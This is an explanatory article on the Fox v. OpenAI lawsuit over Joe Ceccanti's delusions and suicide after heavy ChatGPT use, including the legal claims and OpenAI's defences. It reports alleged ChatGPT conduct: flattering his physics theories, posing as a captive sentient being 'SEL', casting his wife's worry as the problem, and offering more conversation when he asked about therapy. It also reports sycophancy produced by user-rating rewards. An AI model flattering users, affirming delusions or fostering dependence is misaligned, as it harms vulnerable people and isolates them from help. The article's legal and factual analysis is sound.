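# The Joe Ceccanti lawsuit against OpenAI and the dispute over ChatGPT and delusions

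## Joe Ceccanti's use of ChatGPT and his death

Joe Ceccanti was a 48-year-old shelter worker and activist from north-western Oregon who came to believe that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was sentient. He used it very heavily in the spring of 2025, stayed in a psychiatric facility, and then returned to the chatbot before dying by suicide on 7 August. On 6 November 2025 his wife, Kate Fox, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles, alleging that ChatGPT's design had brought on his delusions and led to his death. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed her suit and six others that day. The seven suits concern four people who died and three who survived.

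Most of what the public knows about Ceccanti's last months comes from people close to him. According to Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT’s Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say*, published the day after the filing, Fox spoke to the online magazine Futurism several times, both before and after his death. Her lawyers have published summaries of the complaint. Varsha Bansal's Guardian feature of 28 February 2026 gives the fullest chronology, drawing on Fox, her friend Robin Richardson and chat logs that the newspaper saw. As a plaintiff, Fox now has an interest in winning the case, so it matters that she gave some of her account before the lawsuit and that the logs don't depend on anyone's memory.

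ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that composes replies by predicting likely text. During these events the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which the lawsuit calls defective. In *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, the month of Ceccanti's death, and made changes meant to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user whether or not the user is right. OpenAI had by then admitted that one GPT-4o update had this problem and withdrawn it. In *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, Belshaw quotes a company statement that described that version's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Before the withdrawal, one user showed how easily the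 model would endorse a message from someone who said he had realised he was a prophet.

ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from earlier conversations, such as a name or a shared story, into later ones. In April 2025, OpenAI extended it to cover all of a user's past conversations, according to Futurism's *Reality Break*, an article about another man who is suing the company.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include hallucinations, disordered thought and delusions. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* defines a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions or psychosis that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Neither this label nor "AI-related delusional disorder", the term Fox's lawyers prefer, is a recognised diagnosis.

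### From a housing project to "SEL"

Ceccanti was among ChatGPT's earliest users and had no trouble with it at first, according to *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the case page that Fox's lawyers at Tech Justice Law maintain. He wanted help with a plan that he and Fox had for their land. The Guardian describes it as low-cost housing in Clatskanie, a small town near the Columbia River. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), announcing the suits, called it a nature-based sanctuary for people in need, and Harrison Dupré called it a construction and permaculture project (permaculture is designing land to work like a natural ecosystem). All three evidently describe the same plan. The accounts disagree on where he lived. The law center says Astoria, about 35 miles west of Clatskanie, while Harrison Dupré places the project at the couple's home in "rural Oregon".

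In September 2024 Ceccanti blacked out, and doctors diagnosed diabetes. The Guardian reported that his use of ChatGPT grew after that. His lawyers' account of the same period does not mention the illness. The law center says he became isolated as his social circle shrank, and ChatGPT went from being a tool to a confidant. Tech Justice Law links the change to the release of GPT-4o.

The dates fit that last explanation only loosely. GPT-4o had been out for four months when he blacked out and for about ten when his heaviest use began. The model may still have contributed, since OpenAI kept changing it and a habit can take months to build. But the release alone can't explain the timing, and the illness and the isolation may each explain part of it. The April 2025 memory upgrade came too late to have started the heavy use, although it may have affected what followed.

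In early 2025, Ceccanti moved from ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan to the $200-a-month plan. The Guardian reported that from mid-March he was spending at least 12 hours a day with the chatbot. By Fox's count, 11 June was day 86 of this period, which would mean it began on 18 March. At 12 hours a day, those 86 days total more than a thousand hours.

Over these months he came to believe that he was talking to a being called "SEL" and that he could set it free. Fox's lawyers allege that ChatGPT itself used the name and persona. In the law center's summary, the chatbot began to reply as a sentient entity called SEL, addressed Ceccanti as "Joy" and affirmed his theories about the cosmos. He also became convinced that he had "broken" mathematics and physics, and the conversations turned to AI deities. According to Tech Justice Law, his messages and ChatGPT's eventually became symbols, gibberish and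 scraps of poetry. The law center alleges that his speech offline deteriorated in the same way. He neglected his hygiene and began calling himself "Cat Kine Joy".

Ceccanti seems to have remained somewhat open to other views. In April 2025 he asked ChatGPT about seeing a therapist, according to the complaint as reported in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special*. When Fox voiced her worry, he told the chatbot that she thought he was being brainwashed. How ChatGPT responded when he raised these concerns is a large part of Fox's case.

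He also lost his job at the shelter. The law center reports that he was relieved, because it left him more time for ChatGPT.

### The June breakdown

An earlier account of these weeks almost certainly concerns the same man. In June 2025, while Ceccanti was still alive, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) quoted an unnamed woman whose husband had gone to ChatGPT for help with a permaculture and construction project. He then announced that he had brought forth a sentient AI, had "broken" maths and physics with it, and had a mission to save the world. His employer let him go because of his erratic behaviour. The article does not identify the couple, so the link is an inference, but a strong one because the details match closely and Futurism was interviewing Fox before her husband died.

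If the woman is Fox, the article is the closest we have to a record made during the crisis. The woman's husband had stopped sleeping and was losing weight fast. He urged her to talk to ChatGPT herself so that she would see what he meant, but what she saw on the screen struck her as flattery. The article dates his first use of ChatGPT to "about 12 weeks" earlier, which seems inconsistent with the later accounts. Twelve weeks before the middle or end of June is late March or early April, close to the start of the 86 days. Most likely, she was dating the change in him, and the article confused this with his first use of ChatGPT.

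On 11 June, at Fox's urging, Ceccanti stopped using ChatGPT. The law center says he quit "cold turkey" and then had withdrawal symptoms and a psychiatric break. Tech Justice Law adds that he could not recognise himself or his wife. The Guardian reported that he entered psychiatric care on the third day. He was held without his consent. According to the June article, the wife and a friend had gone out to buy enough petrol to reach the hospital and came back to find the husband endangering his own life, and the friend called an ambulance.

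The accounts differ on how Ceccanti's collapse related to his quitting ChatGPT. In the lawyers' summaries and The Guardian's chronology, he collapsed after he quit. The June article doesn't mention quitting. It says the husband's condition worsened, he stopped sleeping, and he "eventually" broke with reality. Harrison Dupré's November article also goes straight from the delusions to an emergency. These accounts can all be true, since he may already have been very ill when he quit, and Fox had presumably begged him to stop because he was. The distinction matters medically, but the published accounts don't settle how much of the breakdown was set off by abrupt withdrawal and how much was already under way.

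The three accounts describe Ceccanti's illness differently, and none gives a diagnosis from the doctors who treated him. Harrison Dupré describes an acute manic episode. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood that can occur with or without psychosis. The law center describes a psychiatric break, and Tech Justice Law describes a psychic break.

### The return to ChatGPT and the last days

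The facility discharged Ceccanti after a week, around 20 June, about seven weeks before he died. According to the law center's summary, he improved briefly, then resumed using ChatGPT and quit therapy. The Guardian reports that he resumed using it in Portland, Oregon. Much less has been published about these weeks than about the spring, and the published accounts do not include how many hours a day he used ChatGPT during them.

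Days before his death, a friend helped Ceccanti disconnect a second time, according to the law center. He then had another acute crisis, which Fox told Futurism was also connected to his use of ChatGPT. He went to a behavioural health centre for evaluation, which released him within hours.

Sources disagree on how long he was then out of contact. The Guardian reports that he was missing for several hours, while Harrison Dupré gives "a roughly two-day period". Tech Justice Law's summary mentions the release and the death in one sentence and gives no interval. The discrepancy affects how much weight to give the centre's decision in explaining his death. If he died the same day, clinicians had seen him at close to his worst and released him. If he died two days later, the published accounts contain almost nothing about the time in between.

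According to the law center's summary, Ceccanti had stopped using ChatGPT for a second time before he died. Harrison Dupré and Tech Justice Law mention no second stop. If the law center is right, both of his acute crises happened around the time he tried to quit. The published dates put the first crisis no more than three days after the attempt. Fox's lawyers treat this timing as evidence that he was dependent on ChatGPT. But he may have already been getting worse and stopped because friends and family pressed him to, and two episodes in one person are too few to tell which explanation is right.

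### Suicide, depression and the chat logs

The Guardian found no discussion of suicide in the chat logs it saw. The law center's announcement also mentions none in its account of Ceccanti, which covers his grandiose and religious beliefs, isolation and two breakdowns. But it describes exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide, some on the day of the death, for each of the other three people whose deaths led to suits that day.

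His lawyers' petition to bring the cases before one judge, which accompanies the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), nonetheless lists "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death" as harms that ChatGPT caused him. The phrase is weak evidence about Ceccanti in particular, because the petition repeats it word for word for all five deaths it covers. It also doesn't strictly contradict the logs, since a person can have suicidal thoughts without typing them. If the emergency in the June article was his, he put his life at risk about eight weeks before he died. The logs do count against any suggestion that he planned his death with the chatbot or that it coached him.

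Fox told The Guardian that her husband had no history of depression, and told Futurism that he had no history of psychotic illness. Neither statement is a clinical finding, and she could have missed slight early symptoms. However, if Fox is the woman in the June article, she said there that her husband had never had mania, delusions or psychosis. She would have said this a little over four months before she sued anyone, while she was trying to get him well, so it is hard to dismiss as a claim prepared for a lawsuit. In August, after his death, she called what had happened to him an "unprecedented type of crisis" and said she did not want anybody else to lose someone to it.

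## Kate Fox's case against OpenAI

Fox's suit, *Fox v. OpenAI*, is case number 25STCV32379 in Los Angeles Superior Court. A petition in the Superior Court of California's file lists four defendants: OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, LLC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Altman. Fox is suing for her own loss as Ceccanti's widow. She is also suing for the harm he suffered while he was alive, as his "successor-in-interest", the person who may carry on a dead person's legal claims.

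Fox wants damages and a court order that would, in the words of Tech Justice Law, "prevent others from being subjected to what happened to Joe". The firm's summary doesn't give the terms of that order. Fox's terms may differ, but a complaint by the same lawyers for another client, Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), seeks prominent warnings about psychological dependence, reports to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal or delusional thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

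The seven suits also concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking. The three survivors' stories are closer to Ceccanti's. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, Jacob Irwin came to believe he had worked out how to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new layer of mathematics and Hannah Madden that she was "a cosmic traveler".

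### How ChatGPT allegedly drew him in

Fox's lawyers argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that makes people dependent on it. The model kept track of past conversations, wrote in a warm, human-like way, flattered the user and followed up in ways that prolonged the exchange. ChatGPT was available at any hour and tended to agree with Ceccanti, whereas a friend who heard his theories every day would eventually have disagreed or needed to sleep.

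The lawyers allege that the chatbot then began to answer as SEL. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* quotes Fox's complaint as alleging that ChatGPT led Ceccanti to believe it was a sentient being that "could control the world" if he could "free her" from "her box". If so, the delusion gave him a task, and a man who thinks that a captive mind depends on him has a strong reason to keep talking to it and will probably feel guilty about stopping.

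ChatGPT also praised his ideas about physics. In a reply that the law center quotes, it called his solution to a "2D circular time key paradox" a "monumental achievement" and said it showed "a profound understanding of the nature of time, space, and reality itself".

After Fox told Ceccanti that she was worried, he wrote to ChatGPT, "The mirror terrifies her." The law center quotes the reply as "Your concern for Kate is valid… The mirror can be terrifying… I'm here." ChatGPT repeated his metaphor and treated Fox as the person with the problem, although he had just told it that she thought he was being brainwashed. If the ellipses mark cuts by the lawyers, the missing words might include advice to listen to her. As quoted, the reply is a good example of what the lawyers mean by a design that mirrors the user.

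According to the lawsuit, other people became a smaller and smaller part of Ceccanti's life. ChatGPT called him "Brother Joseph" and went along with his religious ideas. When he asked about seeing a therapist, according to TechCrunch's report on the complaint, it didn't help him find one and instead offered to keep talking with him. When he stopped using ChatGPT in June, he had a crisis that the lawyers describe as withdrawal.

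One side chose these few quotations from more than a thousand hours of use, and the law center gives no dates for them. They also don't show who first brought up SEL. Language models readily take on a character that a user suggests, so OpenAI could argue that Ceccanti invented her and the chatbot went along with it. That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT started the delusion more than the claim of a defective design, because going along with a user's false beliefs is a large part of the defect the lawyers allege in GPT-4o.

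### What OpenAI allegedly did

The law center alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so it could release GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, ahead of Google's Gemini. There is fairly good evidence that the launch was rushed. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint for Irwin quotes an OpenAI employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". It also cites an admission by the company's preparedness team that the testing was "squeezed". The evidence for the one-week figure is weaker, because the complaint attributes it only to unnamed "reports".

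The law center also says that leading safety researchers resigned in protest. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, did leave within days of GPT-4o's launch. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but the remarks the lawyers quote are about the company's priorities and his team's lack of computing power, and don't mention the model's tests.

Even if the testing was rushed, it's unclear whether a longer round would have helped Ceccanti. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, and more weeks of its testing could easily have missed the model's tendency to flatter users. OpenAI had also been updating the model for about ten months by the time his heaviest use began.

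Another criticism in the Irwin complaint fits Ceccanti's situation better, though the published summaries of Fox's suit don't include it. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, based on a document the company published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of this kind, but Ceccanti was talking to it for most of the day. On 26 August 2025, 19 days after his death, OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is strong evidence that the weakness existed, but it doesn't show when OpenAI found out about it.

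Tech Justice Law also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened ChatGPT's protections on self-harm and suicide. The Irwin complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. According to the lawyers, GPT-4o was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. They say the rules required a flat refusal for copyrighted material but only "extra care" for suicide. If that description is right, the rules were badly thought out, but the lawyers would need to compare them with stricter earlier ones to show that OpenAI weakened them. The allegation also has little to do with Ceccanti if he never mentioned suicide to the chatbot, because he needed a safeguard against delusions.

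The allegation that OpenAI failed to interrupt dangerous conversations is more relevant to Ceccanti. The law center says OpenAI could detect such conversations, direct people to help and flag messages for human review, but chose not to. Adam Raine's parents had made the same claim in August 2025, when they sued over their 16-year-old son's death. They pointed out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

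The comparison with copyright is somewhat too simple, because a request for song lyrics is easy to recognise, while a long conversation about time paradoxes might come from someone who is ill or someone writing a novel. But OpenAI wouldn't have needed a diagnosis to notice that one account was active for 12 hours a day, week after week. The Irwin complaint also cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million users. So the company had some way of finding these conversations by then, and its internal records may show whether it could already do so in the spring.

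### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best public evidence on flattery comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that the company acknowledged made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". It withdrew the update within days, after users complained.

The Tech Justice Law Project complaint for Irwin quotes OpenAI's explanation. During training, a model receives a score, or reward, for each answer and learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI said the change had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also admitted it had not thought enough about how people's use of the chatbot changes over months.

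These statements help Fox most on the question of what OpenAI knew. Weeks before Ceccanti's breakdown in June, the company publicly acknowledged that its training methods could produce a flattering chatbot.

They help her less on causation. Ceccanti was already using ChatGPT for 12 hours a day in mid-March, and he kept using it for about six weeks after the withdrawal. A version that was live for a few days can't explain most of that use. Irwin's lawyers argue that the withdrawal did not undo what was happening to him, and Fox could argue the same about her husband. OpenAI's own wording gives her some support, because it refers to a signal that held sycophancy in check, which implies that the model already tended toward sycophancy.

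Tech Justice Law also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged a strategy of releasing poorly tested products to see what would happen. This probably refers to a public conversation on 11 April 2025, in which Altman said that the company learns to build safe systems through "this iterative process of deploying them to the world" and getting feedback while the stakes are "relatively low". Altman was defending gradual release, so the lawyers' paraphrase is hostile. But a jury might not think the stakes were low, since by the time he spoke Ceccanti had been spending 12 hours a day with ChatGPT for more than three weeks.

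### What Fox has to prove

Courts have little experience with claims like these. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's note on the Shamblin suit, describes the claims in such cases as novel. Fox's lawyers wrote in November 2025 that no product liability case over a chatbot had gone to trial.

Fox's main claims rest on strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. She has to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, then show that a defect in it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The defect need not have been the only factor, which is important here because the diabetes diagnosis and Ceccanti's isolation may also have contributed.

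A design defect is a flaw in how a maker designed a product, as opposed to a fault in one copy of it. California has two tests for this, and Fox needs to meet only one:

- **Consumer expectations.** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Fox can argue that nobody who signs up for help with a housing project expects the software to present itself as a captive being. OpenAI might reply that 12 hours a day is not ordinary use, but the test covers foreseeable use, and OpenAI sold a $200-a-month plan to its heaviest users.
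- **Risk against benefit.** A design is also defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the California Supreme Court, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. Hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, so Fox would do better to attack particular features. She doesn't have to show that the world would be better off without chatbots, only that OpenAI could have offered one with less flattery, or with a limit on very long sessions, at little cost to everyone else.

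The second test looks more promising for her, because it would turn the trial towards OpenAI's own choices and the alternatives it had.

To prove failure to warn, Fox must show that OpenAI knew of the danger, or could have known of it from the science of the time, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have made a difference. The last requirement is awkward for her because she warned her husband herself and for a long time he did not listen. Her best answer is that a notice in 2024, before he believed in SEL, would have reached him while he was still using ChatGPT as a tool, and could have alerted her as well.

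The negligence case largely overlaps with the strict liability case, but it requires Fox to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The evidence about rushed testing matters most here. Under strict liability it is mainly background, because a well-tested product can still be defective.

The unfair competition claim relies on a California law against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It can lead to refunds and court orders but not damages, so it is useful to Fox mainly as a way to make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Irwin's lawyers argue under the same law that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence, but that argument doesn't appear in the published summaries of Fox's suit.

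Fox's wrongful death claim is for her own loss, and it depends on her proving one of the other wrongs. She must also link the chatbot to the death itself, which is harder than linking it to the delusions. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of responsibility. But in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a defendant who negligently caused a mental illness could be liable if the illness produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. Fox would therefore want to show that her husband was still severely ill on 7 August and that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of the illness. The second point depends on an unsettled medical dispute.

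### The claim that OpenAI aided a suicide

The hardest claim is negligence per se, which means proving negligence by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the harm. According to the petition in the Superior Court of California file, Fox and the other three families rely on section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, described there as covering "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide".

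The argument that ChatGPT encouraged suicide is easier to make in the Lacey case than in Ceccanti's. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that ChatGPT gave Lacey, who was 17, explicit instructions and that he followed them. There is no public evidence of anything similar in Ceccanti's case. The Guardian found no discussion of suicide in the logs it saw, and according to the law center, he had stopped using ChatGPT before he died.

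Fox might have messages that The Guardian did not see. Her lawyers could also argue that some of the mystical talk amounted to encouragement, for example if ChatGPT had described death as a way to reach SEL. None of the published replies does this. A court would have to read the statute very broadly to accept that reinforcing a delusion counts as encouraging whatever the deluded person later does.

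The word "deliberate" also poses a problem. A chatbot can't commit a crime, so Fox would presumably have to show that Altman or the company acted intentionally. Her lawyers describe recklessness in pursuit of market share, and nothing in their summaries suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

Fox may no longer rely on negligence per se. Her petition dates from November 2025, and Tech Justice Law's page on her case, which the firm updated after February 2026, doesn't list the claim. The list may be incomplete, but Tech Justice Law Project's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a wrongful death complaint from June 2026, doesn't include the claim either. Losing it would weaken Fox's case only slightly, because she could still try to prove ordinary negligence with the evidence about testing, warnings and the failure to interrupt.

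## OpenAI's response and the course of the case

OpenAI has said little about Ceccanti himself. In November 2025 it called the situation behind the seven suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It did not address Fox's specific allegations in its statement to The Guardian for the February 2026 feature. Neither statement commits the company to a position in court.

OpenAI has no published answer to Fox's complaint. An answer is the document in which a defendant admits or denies the allegations and lists its defences. The best guide to what one might contain is OpenAI's late November 2025 answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by Adam Raine's parents. OpenAI published a blog post alongside that answer, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect".

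In its answer, OpenAI denied the claims and raised lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and the federal law Section 230 as defenses, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of his chats, in a statement to which it later referred PolitiFact. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

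Much of this would not apply to Fox's case. The Guardian found no talk of suicide in the logs it saw, so there may have been nothing to prompt a referral to a crisis line. Fox also says her husband had no psychiatric history. The complaint about selective quotation would apply, because the unpublished messages could include replies urging Ceccanti to sleep or see a doctor, though they could also include worse replies than the ones his lawyers quoted.

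### What OpenAI has changed

On 4 August 2025, three days before Ceccanti died, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. In the same post, it wrote that GPT-4o had in some instances fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such instances rare. Later that month, OpenAI also admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but the earlier statement relates more directly to Fox's allegations because it concerns delusions. The post doesn't show how long OpenAI had known about the problem.

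GPT-5 came out on 7 August, the day Ceccanti died. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Paying users could therefore use GPT-4o for about six months after OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognize delusions.

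OpenAI made a larger change in October 2025, saying it had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, avoid affirming beliefs with no basis in reality and point people towards help. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. In a separate automated test, the updated model met OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations.

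OpenAI wrote the guidelines and chose the conversations for their difficulty, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Even so, the 27% suggests that the model OpenAI first brought in to replace GPT-4o still handled delusions poorly, and that the real improvement came about two months later. A 39% reduction also leaves about three in five of the bad answers.

Outside tests of GPT-5 were less favorable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. That test came before the October update and did not cover delusions. Role-plays that psychologists conducted for The Guardian, posing as patients, were closer to Ceccanti's situation. In results published at the end of November, the psychologists described ChatGPT encouraging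 a character who believed that he was invincible and that cars could not hurt him. The role-plays show that the problem was not confined to GPT-4o, but there were too few to establish how often it happens, and some may have predated the update. OpenAI has since replaced the models in both tests.

The changes may also matter as evidence. California law generally bars a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make one. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. Fox could use the October update to argue that a safer design was feasible, if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

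### Product, service or speech

OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If that argument succeeds, Fox will lose her strict liability claims and have to prove that the company was negligent. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that software can be badly designed just as a car can.

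The leading ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the company argued that her suit blamed speech for a user's harm, as failed suits over music, films and video games had, and that product liability does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

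In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Bloomberg Government reported that she rejected the free speech argument, but she wrote, more cautiously, that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains this kind of distinction on the grounds that the alleged harm comes from how the system works, including its defaults and lack of safeguards, and not from what any one message expresses.

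The distinction between content and design would help Fox, but it is hard to apply to her evidence. A tendency to praise whatever a user proposes is a matter of design, but a jury can only see it through messages, such as the one calling Ceccanti's theory a "monumental achievement," and those messages are content. OpenAI could therefore object at trial that Fox is really suing over what ChatGPT said.

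Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it doesn't bind any court in California.

Older cases applying California law offer OpenAI some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly because the First Amendment protected the song.

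Fox's best reply to *McCollum* is that Osbourne recorded one song for everybody, while ChatGPT generated its messages for Ceccanti alone, in response to what he had just typed, and nobody at OpenAI had written or read them. That makes it less clear whose free speech the court would be protecting. But users have a right to receive information, and a judge may worry about a rule that makes chatbots avoid religion or speculative physics altogether.

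In a separate federal case, a widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI and has argued that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230 and the terms of use

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The defence looks weak here because ChatGPT generated the replies that Fox complains about. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from other people's writing and from Ceccanti's own prompts, but the statute does not protect a company that helped create the material, even in part. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeal court also allowed a suit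 over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the parents were suing over the app's design.

In *Raine*, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Adam had used the chatbot in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The age and self-harm terms don't fit Ceccanti, who was 48 and, as far as anyone has shown, didn't ask about self-harm. OpenAI also cited a term against treating the chatbot's output as the only source of truth, which would fit him better.

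That term probably wouldn't defeat the case. California courts don't let the maker of a defective product escape strict liability with a disclaimer, and misuse is a complete defence only when the maker could not have foreseen it. It is easy to foresee that people will believe what a chatbot tells them. Comparative fault is a more realistic threat to the case. A jury could reduce the damages if it decided that Ceccanti was partly responsible, for example because he went back to ChatGPT after a week in hospital. Fox would answer that his return was a symptom of the dependence she is suing over.

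### Other causes of the death

California's jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than "remote or trivial". In most cases the jury must also find that the harm would not have happened anyway. This second requirement poses the greater risk to Fox's case, because OpenAI can accept that ChatGPT fed her husband's delusions and still argue that he was developing a manic illness that would have run the same course without ChatGPT.

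The test in *Tate v. Canonica* is whether the impulse to suicide was uncontrollable, so Ceccanti's state of mind in his last hours may matter as much as anything in the chat logs. The staff who assessed him shortly before his death are likely to be central witnesses. If they found him lucid, OpenAI will say that he made his own decision. If they recorded severe psychosis, Fox's case is stronger, but the decision to let him go looks worse.

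OpenAI could then blame the behavioural health centre, which Tech Justice Law says released him "hours later". But in California, someone else's later mistake relieves a defendant of responsibility only if it was highly unusual and the defendant had no reason to expect it, and clinics sometimes discharge people too early. The courts also generally hold whoever caused an injury responsible for additional harm from careless treatment of it. No published evidence shows that this centre was careless.

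The discharge is more likely to affect the amount Fox receives. Since 1986, a defendant in California has had to pay only its own share of damages for harms such as grief and lost companionship. The jury could assign part of the blame to the centre, which Fox hasn't sued, if OpenAI proved that the centre was at fault.

OpenAI may also deny that it had any duty to step in. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has made a related argument in a Florida State shooting case, where it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. *Nally* is a real obstacle to the claim that OpenAI should have interrupted Ceccanti's conversations,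 but less of one to the design claims, in which Fox alleges that the company created the danger.

### The coordinated proceeding

No court has yet applied any of these defences to Fox's complaint in a published ruling. Eight days after suing, she and the other six plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases together with *Raine*. California allows this when suits in different counties share important questions. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, and estimated that preparing for trial would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

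OpenAI supported the request, which would let it produce its staff and documents once instead of many times. It also wanted a pause and had already filed a motion for one. The Raines and First County Bank opposed the request. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines, at least, were probably concerned about delay, since they had sued first and OpenAI had already answered their complaint.

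Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request at a hearing on 30 January 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which he signed on 3 February, covers 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. The higher figure probably includes a suit that Murphy left out because he had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

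Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, nobody could bring evidence disputes to the court or pursue a challenge to a complaint, though the lawyers still had to try to settle any outstanding evidence disputes among themselves. The pause probably explains part of OpenAI's silence on Fox's allegations. Coordination does not merge the suits, and Fox could still have her own trial.

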